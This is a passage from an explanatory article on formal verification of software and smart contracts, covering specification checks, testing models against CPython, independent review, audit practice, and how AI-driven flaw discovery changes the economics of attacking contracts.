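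A solver can check whether all of a rule's assumptions can be met together by searching for a case that satisfies them. For the claim about 3ˣ = 5, it would find no natural number x, which shows that the rule applies to no cases. The check doesn't catch an assumption that can be met but is too narrow, such as one that covers only pools with large balances.

If the formal model can run, engineers can give it and the real program the same inputs and compare the results. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate functions from CPython, the standard version of Python, into Lean. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The project has produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

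Anthropic ran a larger comparison for a Python interpreter that Claude wrote and verified. OpenNET reports that the interpreter behaved the same as CPython on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known edge cases. Such a comparison shows whether a model matches a program, but a model that matches perfectly will also reproduce the program's errors, such as rounding the wrong way.

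**Independent review.** Somebody who didn't write the specification can compare it with the original requirement, preferably before reading the code. Andrews and Zhang count a function as finished only after a second AI agent has approved it. AI reviewers alone aren't enough. Tolmach and Klaus report that AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty Verus specifications, and different models often make the same mistakes. Human reviewers are imperfect too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of them agreed on 76% to 91% of cases.

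The audit firm Least Authority uses formal verification to find possible violations, which human auditors then trace back to the code (Least Authority, *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits*, 2026). Its reviews usually last a few weeks, and it doesn't treat formal verification as a guarantee during them. Searching for violations is a sensible way to use a specification that nobody has fully tested, because a bug found with a flawed model may still be a real bug.

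### When attackers have the same tools

AI also makes it easier to find what a specification leaves out. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Help Net Security's news report *Anthropic* reports that the later model Claude Mythos found more than 10,000, and describes fixing them as the new bottleneck. A contract whose code is permanent can't be fixed after deployment.

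Those counts concern ordinary software, and many contract thefts don't involve a crash or a memory error. Euler and Balancer lost money through logic bugs, in which software runs normally but breaks a rule its developers assumed would hold. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. An attacker may therefore not need elaborate tools to look for a property that nobody wrote down.

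Lower costs also make smaller contracts worth attacking. Suppose one contract in a hundred has a flaw that lets a thief take everything in it. If it costs an attacker $20,000 to examine a contract, the search pays only when contracts hold more than $2 million on average, because

$20,000 ÷ 0.01 = $2,000,000.

If AI reduces the cost to $200, the threshold falls to $20,000. These figures are invented, but the threshold falls in proportion to the cost whatever the true numbers are.

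Gaps in a specification used to be less dangerous because few attackers had the skill to exploit them. Auditors knew about Balancer's rounding errors for years before anyone used them to empty the pools. As attacks become easier to find, developers have less reason to expect that a known but apparently harmless flaw will stay harmless. No amount of searching will find an attack that breaks a proved property while the proof's assumptions hold, so attackers will concentrate on the assumptions and on whatever the specification omits.

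Defenders can run the same searches before deployment and use the results to improve the specification. If an AI finds a way to steal from a contract without breaking any of its written properties, the specification is missing a property. The engineers can then fix the bug and add a property that covers more than that one attack. A property about the value of pool shares would have done this for Balancer.
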